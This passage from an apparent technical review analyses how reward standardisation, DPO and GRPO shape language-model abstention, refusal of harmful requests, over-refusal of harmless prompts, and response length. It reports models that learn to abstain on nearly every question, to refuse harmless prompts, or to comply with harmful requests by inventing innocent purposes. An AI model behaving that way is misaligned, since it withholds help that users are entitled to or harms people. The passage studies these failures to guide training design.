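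The quality of the judge also matters. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule, their model answered 3.6 per cent of questions, all incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A rule like this can reject a correct answer because of its wording. If this happens often, the model loses points for answering even when it could answer correctly.

When a model collapses into abstaining even though the penalty for a wrong answer is tiny, standardisation is a more likely cause. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. With an abstention reward of 0.05, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 5 per cent chance of being correct, but it abstained 99.9 per cent of the time. With no reward for abstaining,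 the same model reached 49 per cent accuracy, far above that threshold.

Their trainer used no KL penalty and standardised this reward within groups of 16, so in any group without a correct answer, a reward of 0.05 has the same effect as a reward of 1. If early answers are right 2 per cent of the time, 72 per cent of groups contain no correct answer, even when the model always answers. If they are right 20 per cent of the time, only 3 per cent of groups contain none.

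This would explain why a warm start prevented the collapse. When Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model and then used an abstention reward of 0.2, it abstained on 24 per cent of questions and reached 49 per cent accuracy. Raising the reward to 0.8 should have moved the threshold from 20 to 80 per cent, but abstentions rose only to 44 per cent, as one would expect if the size of the reward matters only in groups with all three outcomes. The experiment did not vary the standardisation, so the comparison in *EchoSpec* is more direct evidence.

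### Centred advantages and rewards that depend on difficulty

The simplest remedy is to centre rewards without dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps the developer's threshold. Dividing by a large batch's standard deviation should keep it too, though none of these experiments tested that. Neither method prevents the collapse that Che and colleagues produced with RLOO, so the developer still needs a penalty and a set of questions for which answering is worthwhile on average.

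Yang and colleagues combined centred advantages with a penalty of 0.1 and a warm start on successful searches. On seven standard test sets, their 7-billion-parameter agent was right in 47 per cent of the answers it gave, compared with 37 per cent after training for exact matches. It abstained on 38 per cent of questions when the researchers had removed the evidence and on 28 per cent when the evidence was in place, so it only partly distinguished the two cases.

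Other remedies vary the reward with the question's difficulty. In *KARL*, an abstention scores +1 if no response in the group is correct, and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any response is. After standardisation, this changes the advantages less than it appears to, because an abstention already scored higher than a wrong answer in groups without a correct answer. The advantages change only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

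The results fit this analysis. With the new reward alone, the Llama model answered 36.0 per cent of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0 per cent, close to the 34.9 and 53.6 per cent from the fixed scores. Most of the improvement came from a first stage in which half the questions used rewards of 1 and 0. On those questions, groups without a correct answer give no training signal, so they can't push the model towards abstention. With this stage, the model answered 42.7 per cent of questions correctly and 16.7 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest.

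The mixture has to ensure that the model still abstains sometimes. When all questions in the first stage used rewards of 1 and 0, abstentions disappeared and never returned, because the trainer can't reinforce a response that the model no longer produces.

Zhang and colleagues set the reward for abstaining to $1 - p^\gamma$, where $p$ is an earlier model's measured success rate on the question. Lower values of $\gamma$ encourage answering. With $\gamma = 0.2$, answering and abstaining are about equally good at a success rate of 25 per cent. If the model abstains more often than these success rates predict, the trainer lowers the reward for abstaining, if necessary below zero, where abstaining scores worse than a wrong answer. This correction may have worked because standardisation can erase the size of a difference between rewards but not its sign.

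Without a warm start, the method led to 25 per cent abstentions instead of a collapse. With a warm start, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 56 to 66 per cent, while accuracy over all questions fell from 55 to 53 per cent. Whether the model abstains may depend on the setting, though. When Yang and colleagues ran the released model with a limit of four searches, it did not abstain on any of the questions without evidence, and most of its runs ended with a request for another search.

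*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the advantage instead of the reward. It starts from Wei and colleagues' three scores, standardises them as usual, and then adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts. The added term is +1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds.

Adding this number to the reward would also change the other responses' advantages. Suppose a group has one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers. Under the three scores, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.12. Since $\hat p$ is one sixth, the reward for abstaining would become 0.67, which would raise the group's mean and spread and cut the correct answer's advantage to +1.54. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Adding the number after standardisation keeps the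 correct answer at +2.12 and raises an abstention from +0.71 to +1.37.

The gains were small. On 31 sets of questions that test when a model should abstain, the method beat the fixed scores on 17. Average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 72.6 per cent against 72.7. These figures come from one run of 20 steps, so the difference could be due to chance. The method also does not address the abstention trap. In a group of two abstentions and six wrong answers, it raises an abstention's advantage from +1.73 to +2.73, which pushes the model further towards abstaining.

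### A compulsory confidence report

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $q$ in its answer. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose confidence is below $L/(1+L)$. The penalty then becomes a setting that the developer can change without retraining the model. The training reward is

$$w z + 1 - (z-q)^2,$$

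where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is the weight on correctness. The last part is the Brier reward, a proper scoring rule.

The Brier reward alone would give the model a reason to get hard questions wrong. If the model is right 30 per cent of the time and reports that rate, its average Brier penalty is 0.21. If it lowers its success rate to 10 per cent and reports that instead, the penalty falls to 0.09. Giving correctness a weight $w$ above 1 ensures that a higher success rate always earns more. Every response also contains both an answer and a report, so the model can't shut off learning by choosing not to answer.

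With $w = 2$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent on the same mixture of questions that had previously led it to stop answering. The share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47 to about 80 per cent. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer 98 per cent of questions and reached 94 per cent accuracy.

In these runs the model did not state its confidence in words, so Che and colleagues used a small linear predictor to read it from the model's internal state. They cite evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that training can also improve stated confidence. They weighted correctness and the Brier reward equally ($w = 1$). This weighting still favours higher accuracy, but the incentive to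 raise accuracy shrinks to zero as the success rate approaches zero.

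## What happens to refusals of harmful requests?

Relative rewards can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, because they score a refusal only against other answers. When a ranking loss compares two refusals, training can shift probability from both of them to compliance. When every response in a group refuses and gets the same safety score, the reward gives no training signal. How much this matters depends heavily on the training data and on how often the model refused before training.

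### When both answers become less likely

DPO can widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer while making both less likely. Researchers call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability must go to some third answer, and how the network represents the answers determines which one.

Suppose a harmful prompt has three possible answers: a mild refusal, a firm refusal and compliance. Training can change only one internal number $h$, which starts at 0, and the policy is

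$$\pi_h(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{s_y h},$$

with $s_y = 1$ for the mild refusal, 2 for the firm one and −1 for compliance. A judge prefers the mild refusal to the firm one. The log of the ratio between their probabilities changes by $-h$, so DPO can widen the gap only by lowering $h$, which also makes compliance more likely.

| $h$ | Mild refusal (preferred) | Firm refusal (rejected) | Compliance | DPO loss, $\beta = 1$ |
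|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 51% | 2% | 47% | 0.31 |
| −2 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 0.13 |

The loss falls steadily while the model goes from refusing 90 per cent of the time to complying 87 per cent of the time.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in real networks, which have many more internal numbers. They first trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Their theory explains this with the vector $W_z$ that the network uses to score each word $z$. Apart from a constant shared by all words, the log-probability of any third word changes in proportion to $\langle W_z,\, W_+ - W_- \rangle$, where $W_+$ and $W_-$ are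 the vectors for the preferred and rejected words. If the two words have similar meanings, subtracting their vectors removes most of what they share, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

They then took two models that already refused most harmful requests and used DPO to train them to refuse more. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to pick the better one. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, training lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off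 between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues score how similar two answers look to the model:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_+, H_- \rangle - \lVert H_+ \rVert^2,$$

where $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the sums of the network's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. Pairs of two refusals, or of two non-refusals, tended to score highest. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The filter has to be strict, because the drop returned when they kept more than about 15 per cent of the pairs.

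Later theoretical work confirms that the problem lies in the loss. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single DPO step can move probability to a third, unwanted answer, particularly one that was already likely. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the DPO loss also fits an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that objective gives every compared answer at most $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of its reference probability. Their replacement loss divides each answer's $\beta$ by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so halving the preferred answer's probability doubles its $\beta$ and strengthens the push to raise that probability again. This loss reduced displacement when they trained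 a model to summarise Reddit posts, but they did not test it on refusals.

The effects are smaller in newer models and don't always go in the same direction. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the published training stages of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the ordinary and the reasoning branch. Later reinforcement learning lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but the ordinary branch still ended at 3.9 per cent, compared with 3.0 before DPO. The stages use different data, so displacement is only one possible cause. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), DPO slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on the HarmBench test, from 35 to 32 per cent. DPO therefore doesn't always weaken refusals, and the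 clearest danger is in training on pairs of near-identical refusals.

### Refusals in group-relative training

If a group-relative method scores safe responses 1 and unsafe ones 0, a group of eight refusals gives no training signal, because all eight get the same score. If a reward model also grades the refusals for tone, their scores differ slightly, and standardisation magnifies the differences. Training then favours some refusals over others, which could move probability to compliance. Group-relative training has a safeguard against this that fixed pairs lack, because once compliant answers start to appear in the groups, they get negative advantages.

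Fresh samples don't prevent displacement entirely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to one mathematics question at a time and measured the change in the probability of correct responses. This probability barely rose for many questions and fell for some, mostly when the wrong responses were nearly right. Removing all negative advantages made it rise much more, but lowered average test performance by 1.3 per cent. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same problem in models that search for information, but neither paper measured refusals.

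When group-relative training is applied to a model that already refuses harmful requests 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain only refusals, and every response in them gets an advantage of zero. The reward in those groups does not counteract changes learned on other prompts, such as a tendency from mathematics training to always produce an answer. Most of the remaining groups contain a single compliant response. Its advantage is −2.65 with standardisation and −0.88 with centring alone, while each refusal gets +0.38 or +0.13 respectively.

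Silent groups therefore make the correction come in rare, large steps, but they don't remove it. With centring, it still averages seven eighths of the correction from absolute scores, which reinforce the sampled refusals in every group. In the earlier one-parameter policy, suppose that training on other prompts lowers the log-odds of refusing by 0.02 per step, and that the correction from harmful prompts has a learning rate of 1. The refusal rate settles at about 97.7 per cent with centring and 99.2 per cent with standardisation. Without any harmful prompts in the training data, it would keep falling. These figures come from the formula, and none of the experiments in this section measured the effect directly.

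Choosing prompts in advance can remove this correction. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on safety classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes sampling eight responses to each harmful prompt before training and discarding the prompt if all eight were safe or all were unsafe. This saves computation, but a prompt that the model always refused at the start stays excluded even if the model later begins to comply with it.

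A silent group, in which every response gets the same reward, does more harm when the model always complies, because there is then no refusal to reinforce. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models with GRPO on harmful prompts, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. The unsafe responses also became more varied over time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many responses. In a silent group, only this bonus and the KL penalty still affect training. If the model can reach only unsafe responses, the best policy under these two terms is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the KL penalty's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. With equal weights, two unsafe responses with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent move to 75 and 25 per cent, which makes the output more varied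 without making it safer.

GRPO still reduced harmful responses overall. On HarmBench, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 35 to 28 per cent, a somewhat larger drop than with DPO. But for Qwen3-4B, the rate on another test, StrongREJECT, rose from 8 to 32 per cent. Three existing methods that try to recover a signal from silent groups or improve the normalisation were no safer on average than plain GRPO. Adding supervised training on safe reference responses did help, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments it raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24 to 50 per cent. Latif and colleagues instead add safety instructions to the prompt during training, so that the model produces some refusals to learn from, and remove the instructions for testing.

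### Training on mathematics and code

Many reasoning runs contain no harmful prompts, so the reward neither favours nor opposes refusing. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that such training preserves safety. Let $g$ be the chance that a line of reasoning succeeds, $s$ the chance that it is safe, and $w = e^{g/\beta}$. For the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty, they prove that

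$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]\big| \le \frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s, w)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}.$$

If safety and success are independent, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. On a harmful prompt with no checkable answer, every response has the same $g$, so the best policy is the reference policy. But the proof treats each prompt separately. In a real network, an update on a mathematics problem can change the answer to a harmful request that never appeared in training.

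Their measurements mostly support the claim. Over five sets of harmful requests, training on verifiable rewards lowered the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points on average, while supervised training on worked reasoning raised it by 25. However, the first average includes models that refused few of the requests before this training. On BeaverTails, the largest set, the share of harmful answers from one such model fell from 63 to 53 per cent. For a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse, the share rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, although its results on the other four sets hardly changed. Supervised training raised the same model's share on BeaverTails to 28 per cent with one dataset and 50 per cent with another.

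*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found much larger drops in refusal. On StrongREJECT, models that had complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests complied with 60 to 95 per cent after training on harmless mathematics, science or code. Some of these models had learned from demonstrations, some from reinforcement learning alone and some from both. They could still recognise harmful requests, labelling 95 to 99 per cent of them as unsafe when asked, but their reasoning often supplied an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one 7-billion-parameter model's training data raised its refusal rates above 95 per cent without hurting its reasoning.

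Studies disagree partly because they count failures differently. Yong and Bach count an answer as a failure from the second-lowest of five harm ratings, while the classifier that Cho and colleagues use counts only unambiguous cases. Reasoning before the answer can also affect safety, even when the weights stay the same. Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models, and unsafe answers rose in all four, by 2 to 9 points. Results from small tests can also be unreliable. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which studies models trained on their own majority answers, reports a 10-point drop in refusals on a 10-prompt test. Three repeats of a 50-prompt test on the same models gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points.

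The rewarded task also matters. Latif and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3 that had gone straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. The starting model gave unsafe answers to 39 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests. The rate was 10 per cent after training on instruction following, 20 per cent after a mixture of tasks, 26 per cent after code, 35 per cent after mathematics and 56 per cent after tasks labelled "General". In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, training on harmless instruction-following prompts made models comply with harmful requests more often. Those models had already had instruction training, so they had learned refusals that further training could weaken.

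Together, these results suggest that training with verifiable rewards usually weakens refusals less than training on worked reasoning does, but doesn't protect them. They provide little evidence about whether relative scoring causes the weakening. Cho and colleagues compared a published version of one model, trained with GRPO, with their own version, trained with REINFORCE++, and judged the difference slight. On BeaverTails, average harmfulness was similar, at 2.9 and 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the share of harmful answers was 53 per cent with GRPO and 38 per cent with REINFORCE++. Because each version came from a single run by a different team, chance or other differences in training could explain much of that gap.

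### Combining safety with helpfulness

Rewarding safety alone teaches a model to refuse almost everything that resembles its training prompts. In the *Qwen3Guard* report, Qwen3-4B received a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for any other. On a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, its refusal rate rose from 13 to 97 per cent. A second reward gave unsafe responses at most −10, refusals at most −5 and all other responses their helpfulness score. Under this reward, the refusal rate was 5 per cent, and one classifier still rated 98 per cent of responses safe. The model had learned to respond safely to most harmful prompts without refusing outright.

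OpenAI uses a similar idea, called *safe completion*, in GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the reward is the product

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ both run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe response can earn a high reward by answering the question or, where that isn't allowed, by explaining the refusal and offering useful alternatives. The method suits requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, where a general answer may be safe but detailed instructions would not be.

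To test this reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with the reward and one to refuse harmful requests. Human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the first model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent of the second's. The reviewers found the first model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the second in 30 per cent. GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less harmful than those of its predecessor, o3, which had been trained to refuse. On questions about biological risks, 15 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43 per cent of o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways.

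If a trainer uses this product with GRPO, the advantage a refusal gets depends on the other responses in its group. Suppose a bare refusal gets a reward of 0.1, a refusal with good alternatives 0.6 and an unsafe answer 0. In a group of two bare refusals and six unsafe answers, standardisation gives each refusal +1.73, the same as if both had offered good alternatives. If the other six responses are refusals with good alternatives, each bare refusal gets −1.73. Centring alone preserves the difference in size, giving +0.075 in the first group and −0.375 in the second. Standardised training can therefore strongly reinforce bare refusals until the model starts to produce something better. If the model refuses a harmless prompt in the same way all eight times, the group provides no training signal and the mistake remains.

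Making only the safety score relative can directly cause over-refusal. Suppose a harmless question gets two responses, a refusal with safety 0.98 and helpfulness 0.1, and a full answer with safety 0.96 and helpfulness 1. If the reward is the product of the two scores, the answer gets 0.96 and the refusal about 0.10. But if the trainer standardises safety within the group and adds centred helpfulness, the refusal gets $1 - 0.45 = +0.55$ and the answer gets −0.55. The 0.02 difference in safety, which may be noise, outweighs the 0.9 difference in helpfulness.

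Even a well-designed reward can't fully separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the model uses the same parameters for both. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) finds that 82 to 89 per cent of the strength of updates from harmful prompts lies in a small set of internal directions linked to refusal. For 70 to 84 per cent of the harmless prompts that models wrongly refused, the updates met a mathematical condition sufficient for them to pull the prompt towards refusal.

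Chen and colleagues found that GRPO made an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model much safer, but also raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous from 0.4 to 25.6 per cent. In three other models, the rate rose by at most about 5 percentage points. Their own method scores responses to harmful prompts on safety alone. For harmless prompts, it uses the lower of the safety score and the average of safety, usefulness and honesty, so a safe but useless refusal can't score well. It also adds an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only, which keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With both the reward and the penalty, Qwen3-8B refused 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with 7.8 per cent without the reward and 6.6 per cent without the extra penalty.

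## What do these reward schemes teach about effort and length?

Comparing rewards gives each response one advantage, which the trainer spreads over the response's tokens. Many trainers divide by the response's length when they do this, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Developers also penalise length directly. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove the effect of that penalty's size, just as it can with the penalty for a wrong answer.

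### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. Ignoring clipping, the update from one group is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001, so training penalises each token of the long failure a tenth as much.

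The inner sum is the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, so the division replaces the advantage $A_i$ with $A_i/|y_i|$. With a baseline $b$, this has the same effect as giving each response an advantage of $(r-b)/|y|$. If $b$ is 0.5, a correct answer gets 0.005 with 100 tokens and 0.0005 with 1,000, while a wrong answer gets the negatives of those values. A model that can't find the right answer is therefore penalized less if its wrong answer is longer.

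This division by length is a separate step from comparing rewards. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, which get the advantage from a critic rather than a group. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where the divisor is constant because text is packed into sequences of equal length. But the two steps interact. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a wrong answer gets no update, whatever its length. The preference for long failures appears only when a baseline makes their advantages negative. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and wrong responses than on correct ones alone.

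The issue attracted attention because DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses during training, which many researchers took as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by response length explains part of the growth. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, but only GRPO's kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed. The formula predicts this pattern, although the methods also differ in that only GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards.

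*DAPO* changed the same step differently. Its *token-level loss* averages the contributions of all tokens in a group, so tokens with equal advantage have equal weight. Yu and colleagues had noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which the original loss barely penalised. The change raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME only from 41 to 42 per cent, but they report that it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. Correcting the loss may matter more for length than for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and found the same performance trends with Liu and colleagues' corrected loss as with the original.

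### Three ways to price length

To make a model concise, developers add a length penalty to the reward, since removing the division isn't enough. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a version in which a correct answer receives $1 - \gamma|y|$ and a wrong one receives 0, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token.

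Another option is to reward a response for being shorter than the rest of its group. Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used this method. As *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) sets out, the trainer computes

$$S_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct answer gets $S_i$ on top of its reward. A wrong one gets $S_i$ only if it is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus.

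The price can also depend on the success rate. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, charge every response, right or wrong, a cost of

$$\beta\,|y|\,\max(\hat p,\, 1/G),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the group. Extra tokens then cost most on prompts that the model nearly always solves.

In this example, an easy prompt has four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. A hard prompt has three wrong answers of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and a correct one of 8,000. The fixed penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and the third method multiplies that penalty by the success rate. The table shows some of the group-centred advantages.

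| Price of length | Easy, 1,000 tokens | Easy, 4,000 tokens | Hard, correct, 8,000 tokens | Hard, wrong, 2,000 tokens | Hard, wrong, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Fixed cost, correct answers only | +0.075 | −0.075 | +0.45 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Relative to the group (Kimi k1.5) | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Cost times success rate | +0.075 | −0.075 | +0.71 | −0.21 | −0.26 |

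The fixed length penalty takes away 40 per cent of the advantage of the only correct answer to the hard prompt, where the extra tokens were probably needed. *Think Dense, Not Long* calls this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty. Multiplying the penalty by the success rate reduces the loss to 5 per cent. Kimi k1.5's formula takes away 44 per cent because the correct answer is the longest in its group. That formula also depends on relative length, not the absolute number of tokens. Two correct answers of 100 and 110 tokens get the same bonuses, +0.5 and −0.5, as two of 1,000 and 11,000, so the pressure to be brief doesn't ease as answers get shorter.

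Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes most of the differences between these methods. On the easy prompt, where all the answers are correct and differ only in length, the shortest gets an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34 under all three methods. A penalty a thousand times smaller would give the same advantages. On the hard prompt, the correct answer gets +1.73 under the fixed penalty, the same as with no penalty, and +1.67 and +1.73 under the other two. Standardised training therefore makes length matter a lot on prompts that the model always solves and very little on those that it sometimes solves, even when the penalty is fixed.

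This may explain why Xiang and colleagues needed such a small length penalty. Their $\beta$ was $10^{-7}$, so their formula gives a 10,000-token response a penalty of 0.001 when the model always solves the prompt. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 100 steps, and its responses to mathematics problems became about half as long with little loss of accuracy. If their trainer divided by the spread of rewards, as standard GRPO does, the small penalty had its full effect in every group whose answers were all correct.

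### Accuracy and token counts

After training, Xiang and colleagues' model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30 per cent of problems as on the easiest 30 per cent, up from 2.41 times before. The ratio was 4.57 for a model trained with an earlier method, which compares each correct answer's length with the average for its prompt and has no explicit term for difficulty. That fits the worked example, in which a relative scheme adapts to difficulty without such a term, but the two models differed in their training data and other settings.

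*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. LC-R1 and Efficient Reasoning both reward correct answers for being shorter than others in their group. SAGE-GRPO has no length reward, but two of the eight responses in each of its groups come from a search that keeps the lines of reasoning to which the model gives the highest probability per token, and these tend to be short.

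| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 3,871 | 51.9% | 11,305 |
| GRPO | 92.0% | 3,219 | 52.5% | 8,424 |
| LC-R1 | 87.3% | 2,076 | 51.7% | 6,820 |
| Efficient Reasoning | 89.8% | 2,408 | 51.9% | 6,667 |
| SAGE-GRPO | 93.0% | 2,141 | 55.3% | 6,422 |

The two methods with a length reward lost accuracy on MATH-500, the easier test, but not on the AIME. This would be expected if the length reward has the most effect on prompts that the model usually solves. However, the AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence.

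Plain GRPO shortened the responses too, which complicates the earlier account of growing length. It also cut Qwen3-8B's responses on the 2024 AIME by a third, from 15,920 tokens to 10,573, while accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason is that long answers from such models are more often wrong. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that, in 72 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems with both correct and wrong answers, longer answers were more likely to be wrong. A reward for correctness alone would then favour shorter answers, however the loss treats length.

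How the trainer combines the length term with the task reward also matters. In the experiments in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), adding a length term lowered the task reward at every weight tested, while multiplying the task reward by a length term let the task reward keep improving. If a wrong answer scores 0, the product is 0 at any length, so a model can't make up for a wrong answer by being brief. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes a more severe failure, in which accuracy gradually collapses as the penalty comes to dominate once responses pass a certain length.

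*Learning When to Stop* (2025) avoids this trade-off by applying Kimi k1.5's formula only to correct answers and shifting it so that it averages zero among them. Correct answers then stay one point above wrong ones on average, and the group's total reward rises only if accuracy does. *CODA* (2026) describes another variant, ASRR, which penalizes answers longer than the shortest correct one in the group, with a larger penalty as the success rate rises.

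Rewarding extra length doesn't produce useful effort. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several ways of encouraging longer responses. All of them made responses longer, but all except one lowered performance, and fewer responses finished. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, for a given model and question, both very short and very long answers are less often correct.

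### A constant added to every step

Adding a constant to every response's reward has no effect on the average update, but adding one to every step's reward does. If a response or an agent's attempt has $T$ steps with rewards $r_t$, its total becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t + c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + cT.$$

The extra amount $cT$ depends on how long the attempt lasts, so no baseline chosen in advance can remove it. It favours long attempts if $c$ is positive and short ones if $c$ is negative.

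Suppose an agent can try to repair a program, which takes 40 steps and succeeds half the time for a reward of 1, or give up after 2 steps. With no per-step reward or penalty, trying earns 0.5 on average and giving up earns 0. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, trying earns 0.10 and giving up earns −0.02, so the agent should still try. If the penalty is 0.02 per step, trying earns −0.30 and giving up earns −0.04, so training teaches the agent to give up. If the agent instead gets a bonus of 0.02 per step, trying earns 1.3, but taking 100 steps without repairing anything earns 2.0.

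The same constant does no harm if the trainer subtracts it from each token's advantage instead of its reward. Liu and colleagues' derivation shows that a baseline for one token may depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, because its effect on the gradient still averages to zero over the choice of that token. A constant meets this condition, but the factor $1/|y|$ does not, because it depends on tokens the model has not yet written. PPO's optional reward whitening can penalize length because it alters each token's reward, whereas subtracting a mean from the advantages cannot.

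### Responses that run out of room

Trainers limit the length of responses, so they have to decide how to score unfinished ones. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the summarization code gives a score of −1 to any summary that doesn't end within 53 tokens. The reward model can't evaluate such a summary because it was trained to give scores only at the token that marks the end.

The severity of that penalty depends on the arbitrary level of the reward model's scores. Huang et al. set the level so that human-written summaries averaged 0. In one example in their paper, a finished summary from a model before reinforcement learning scored −3.4 and the human one −1.7, so an unfinished summary, at −1, would have outscored both. The PPO-trained model's summary scored 2.9. Adding 5 to the reward model's scores would not change any comparison between finished summaries, but it would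 put all three of these above an unfinished one, which would still score −1. The trained models did learn to finish their summaries, so the penalty evidently worked well enough here.

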